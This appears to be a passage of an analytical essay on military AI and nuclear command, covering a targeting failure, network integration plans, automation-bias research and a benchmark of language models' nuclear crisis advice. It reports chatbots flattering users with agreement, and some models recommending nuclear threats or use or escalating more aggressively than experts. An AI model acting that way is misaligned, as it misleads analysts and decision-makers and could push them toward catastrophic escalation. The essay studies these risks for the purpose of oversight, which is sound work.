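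A missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in late February shows how hard it is to assign blame when AI is one part of a large targeting process. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports an estimated 120 children killed, and TechSpot reports 168 dead, mostly children. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that investigators found two central failures, which were that staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that systems had not exchanged data. The three senators cite reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographic data. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

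Both sides of the argument about slow acquisition can cite this case. Faster modernization could fix unconnected systems and old data, and a better AI tool might have found the missing note. But if AI lets a staff process thousands of targets in the time it once needed for hundreds, each target gets less human attention unless the staff grows. Nuclear planners have had decades to review their target lists in peacetime, but in a crisis they might have to revise them within hours using the same kinds of intelligence.

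Few people are in a position to set rules for these tools. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one office to oversee its responsible use of AI. A GAO audit found that by February 2026, about a month after the strategy required the rest of the department to speed up, the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

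### Plans to link conventional and nuclear networks

The Pentagon also plans to connect its conventional and nuclear command networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to link the sensors, commanders and forces of all the services. The plan has three parts, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI would be used mainly in "make sense", to organize and analyse incoming data so that commanders can decide faster. Integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort. A later version extends the plan to allies.

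There are good reasons to connect nuclear and conventional command networks. Many satellites and radio links already serve both kinds of forces, so damage to one network affects the other. In a war with Russia or China, a president would also need to see how a conventional strike might look to an opponent worried about its nuclear missiles, which is harder when the networks are separate.

The connection would also let AI analysis reach nuclear commanders without anyone proposing AI for NC3. Suppose a tool built to label trucks in satellite images for conventional strike planners mistakes an ordinary convoy for mobile nuclear missiles leaving their base. On linked networks, that label could appear on a display at STRATCOM during a crisis. Officials might have certified the display and the communications link, but that would show only that they carry data correctly, not that the label was right.

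Slow acquisition may still offer some protection, because the two networks can't share data automatically until engineers connect them. Progress seems limited. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025, GAO was still recommending that the department create a framework to guide its investments in the plan and measure progress. But people already move information between the networks by reading a report on one screen and briefing a commander who works at another. The false report about the Chinese ship led to aircraft being mobilized without any new data link.

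### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

If AI output can reach decision-makers through ordinary reports, safety depends heavily on whether people notice its errors. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on this in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, with the adviser described as either highly competent or less so. Participants could then change their answers.

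People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. How much people relied on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described.

This is worrying for a department that has just given chatbots to three million people, because many of them will have some experience of AI but little training in how it fails. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. A trained officer might check more carefully, or less carefully when tired and short of time. Participants identifying an aircraft could also look for the right answer themselves, while an analyst who reads a chatbot's conclusion about a ship's cargo may have no quick way to check it.

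Newer research on language models supports this. Defense One (2026) describes a January study by Wharton business school researchers, which found that people using language models spend less and less time examining the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence and reinforces their existing views. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

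A chatbot that agrees with its user poses a different danger from a wrong aircraft label. An analyst who already suspects that a ship carries weapons parts may ask a leading question, and the chatbot may confirm the suspicion. Nobody has reported how the analyst worded the question about the Chinese ship, so this is only a possible explanation in that case.

The human check eventually succeeded, but one success does not show how often such checks fail. Geo News reports that CNN's sources knew of similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community. If nobody records those errors, officials cannot calculate what share people catch. NORAD had the same problem before June 1980 because it kept no count of the false data its computers produced.

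### What language models recommend in nuclear scenarios

Researchers have also tested what the models recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the most systematic test, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawn partly from research on past crises, and other experts reviewed them. In each scenario, the model had to choose one of a few fixed options to recommend to a state.

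The researchers left the countries in the scenarios unnamed so that they could put different real states into the same situation. They also added sentences to some versions, such as one stating that the crisis threatened the state's survival. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

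| Subject | Scenarios | What the state must decide | Pairs of models (out of 28) that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | How far to go in a crisis, up to nuclear use | 27 |
| Arms control | 25 | Whether to cooperate with an agreement | 10 |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | How strongly to act against another state's nuclear program | 5 |
| Proliferation | 25 | Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 0 |

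Models differed most on escalation. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those GLM answers recommended threats, not use. Google's Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent, but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 percent. A commander could therefore get quite different advice depending on which company held the contract.

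When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, its advice also varied, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences about threats raised the rate for three models. Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, because a good adviser would also treat North Korea's situation differently from Britain's. Jensen and colleagues note that their design cannot show whether such differences are appropriate.

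Staff can therefore easily check how consistent a model's advice is by asking the same question several times. This would be much less useful for catching a mistake like the one about the ship if the chatbot misread the same document each time.

No person took part in the decisions, so tests like this cannot show whether a president or general would follow a recommendation, ignore it or notice that it was odd. Real users also ask open questions and supply their own data, whereas the benchmark offered fixed options. Jensen and colleagues chose that format so they could change one thing at a time and compare answers directly, and they do not present it as a picture of how officials use AI. They reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer their makers' newest by the end of the year.

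Other studies that Jensen and colleagues review have similar limits. In one simulated war between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts playing the same game. In another study, models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions. A more useful experiment for nuclear command would give officers the same scenario with and without a model's advice, plant errors in some of the advice, and measure how often the officers' choices changed.

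### Do slow official systems push staff towards general tools?

Slow procurement might worsen the danger from AI tools outside NC3. If official systems are old and hard to use, staff may turn to whatever else is available. The 1979 false alarm is a clear example. NORAD was testing software on its live computers only because it lacked the money for a separate test computer.

The evidence on chatbots is weaker. Geo News reports that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking. Combining a manifest, public records and intercepted signals is laborious when each sits in a separate system, and a chatbot makes it easy. But nobody has reported that the analyst in the ship case chose a chatbot because an official system was too slow. The department's leaders were also urging staff to use AI, so much of this use follows policy rather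 than bypassing it. Staff would probably like chatbots even if the official systems were excellent.

The earlier model of delay can show when such workarounds matter. Suppose staff use general tools that add *w* serious failures per year during the delay, and they stop using them once the official system arrives. If *a* is the old system's failure rate, *c* the new system's rate after repairs, *D* the delay and *H* the whole period, waiting gives *aD* + *wD* + *c*(*H* − *D*) expected failures.

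In the earlier invented example with the less safe old system, waiting ten years and repairing faults gave 0.06 expected failures, compared with 0.09 for fielding now. If workarounds during the wait added 3 failures per thousand years, waiting would also give 0.09 and lose its whole advantage. If staff kept using the general tools after the official system arrived, those tools would add the same risk whether it was fielded now or later, so they would no longer be a reason to hurry.

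Leaders can also lower *w* directly, without faster procurement, by restricting which tools may handle nuclear-related intelligence or by requiring a second person to check the sources. Such a rule needs no new satellite or radar and could take effect within weeks.

### What isolation and independent sensors still protect

The first premise is best supported for the missile-warning chain. NC3 networks are largely separate from the networks where staff use chatbots, and there is no public evidence that a language model feeds the formal assessment of an attack. A false intelligence report cannot make an infrared satellite detect a launch or a radar detect a missile. American leaders would expect both kinds of sensor to show a large attack before concluding that one was under way.

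Independent sensors limit the influence of bad intelligence but do not remove it. In an invented example, a satellite warning is 10,000 times as likely during a real attack as when there is none, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 10,000. A matching radar detection multiplies them by another 10,000, while a clear radar screen divides them by 100. Either way, the final odds still depend on what people believed beforehand.

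| Chance of an attack, judged from intelligence | After a satellite warning | If radar then confirms it | If radar then shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (a quiet day) | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a thousand (after an alarming report) | 91% | Over 99.9% | 9% |

On a quiet day, officers would rightly treat the satellite warning as almost certainly false. After an alarming intelligence report, the same warning looks like a probable attack until radar can check it, and waiting for the radar uses up part of the few minutes the president has to decide. Even if the radar shows nothing, an attack looks about 900 times more likely than it would on a quiet day. If a chatbot had invented the intelligence report, its error would have affected the nuclear decision without passing through any NC3 equipment.

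Commanders can reduce this effect by having the warning crew assess the sensor data before reading new intelligence, and by checking the original sources of any report that raises the perceived chance of attack. Officials essentially took the second step with the report about the Chinese ship, though they had more time than a president would have after a missile warning.

Sensors offer no such check on decisions that begin without a missile launch. A president might consider using nuclear weapons first because a conventional war was going badly or because intelligence indicated that an opponent was about to use its own. Satellites and radars cannot confirm an opponent's intentions, so the president would depend almost entirely on intelligence and planning staff, who already use AI.
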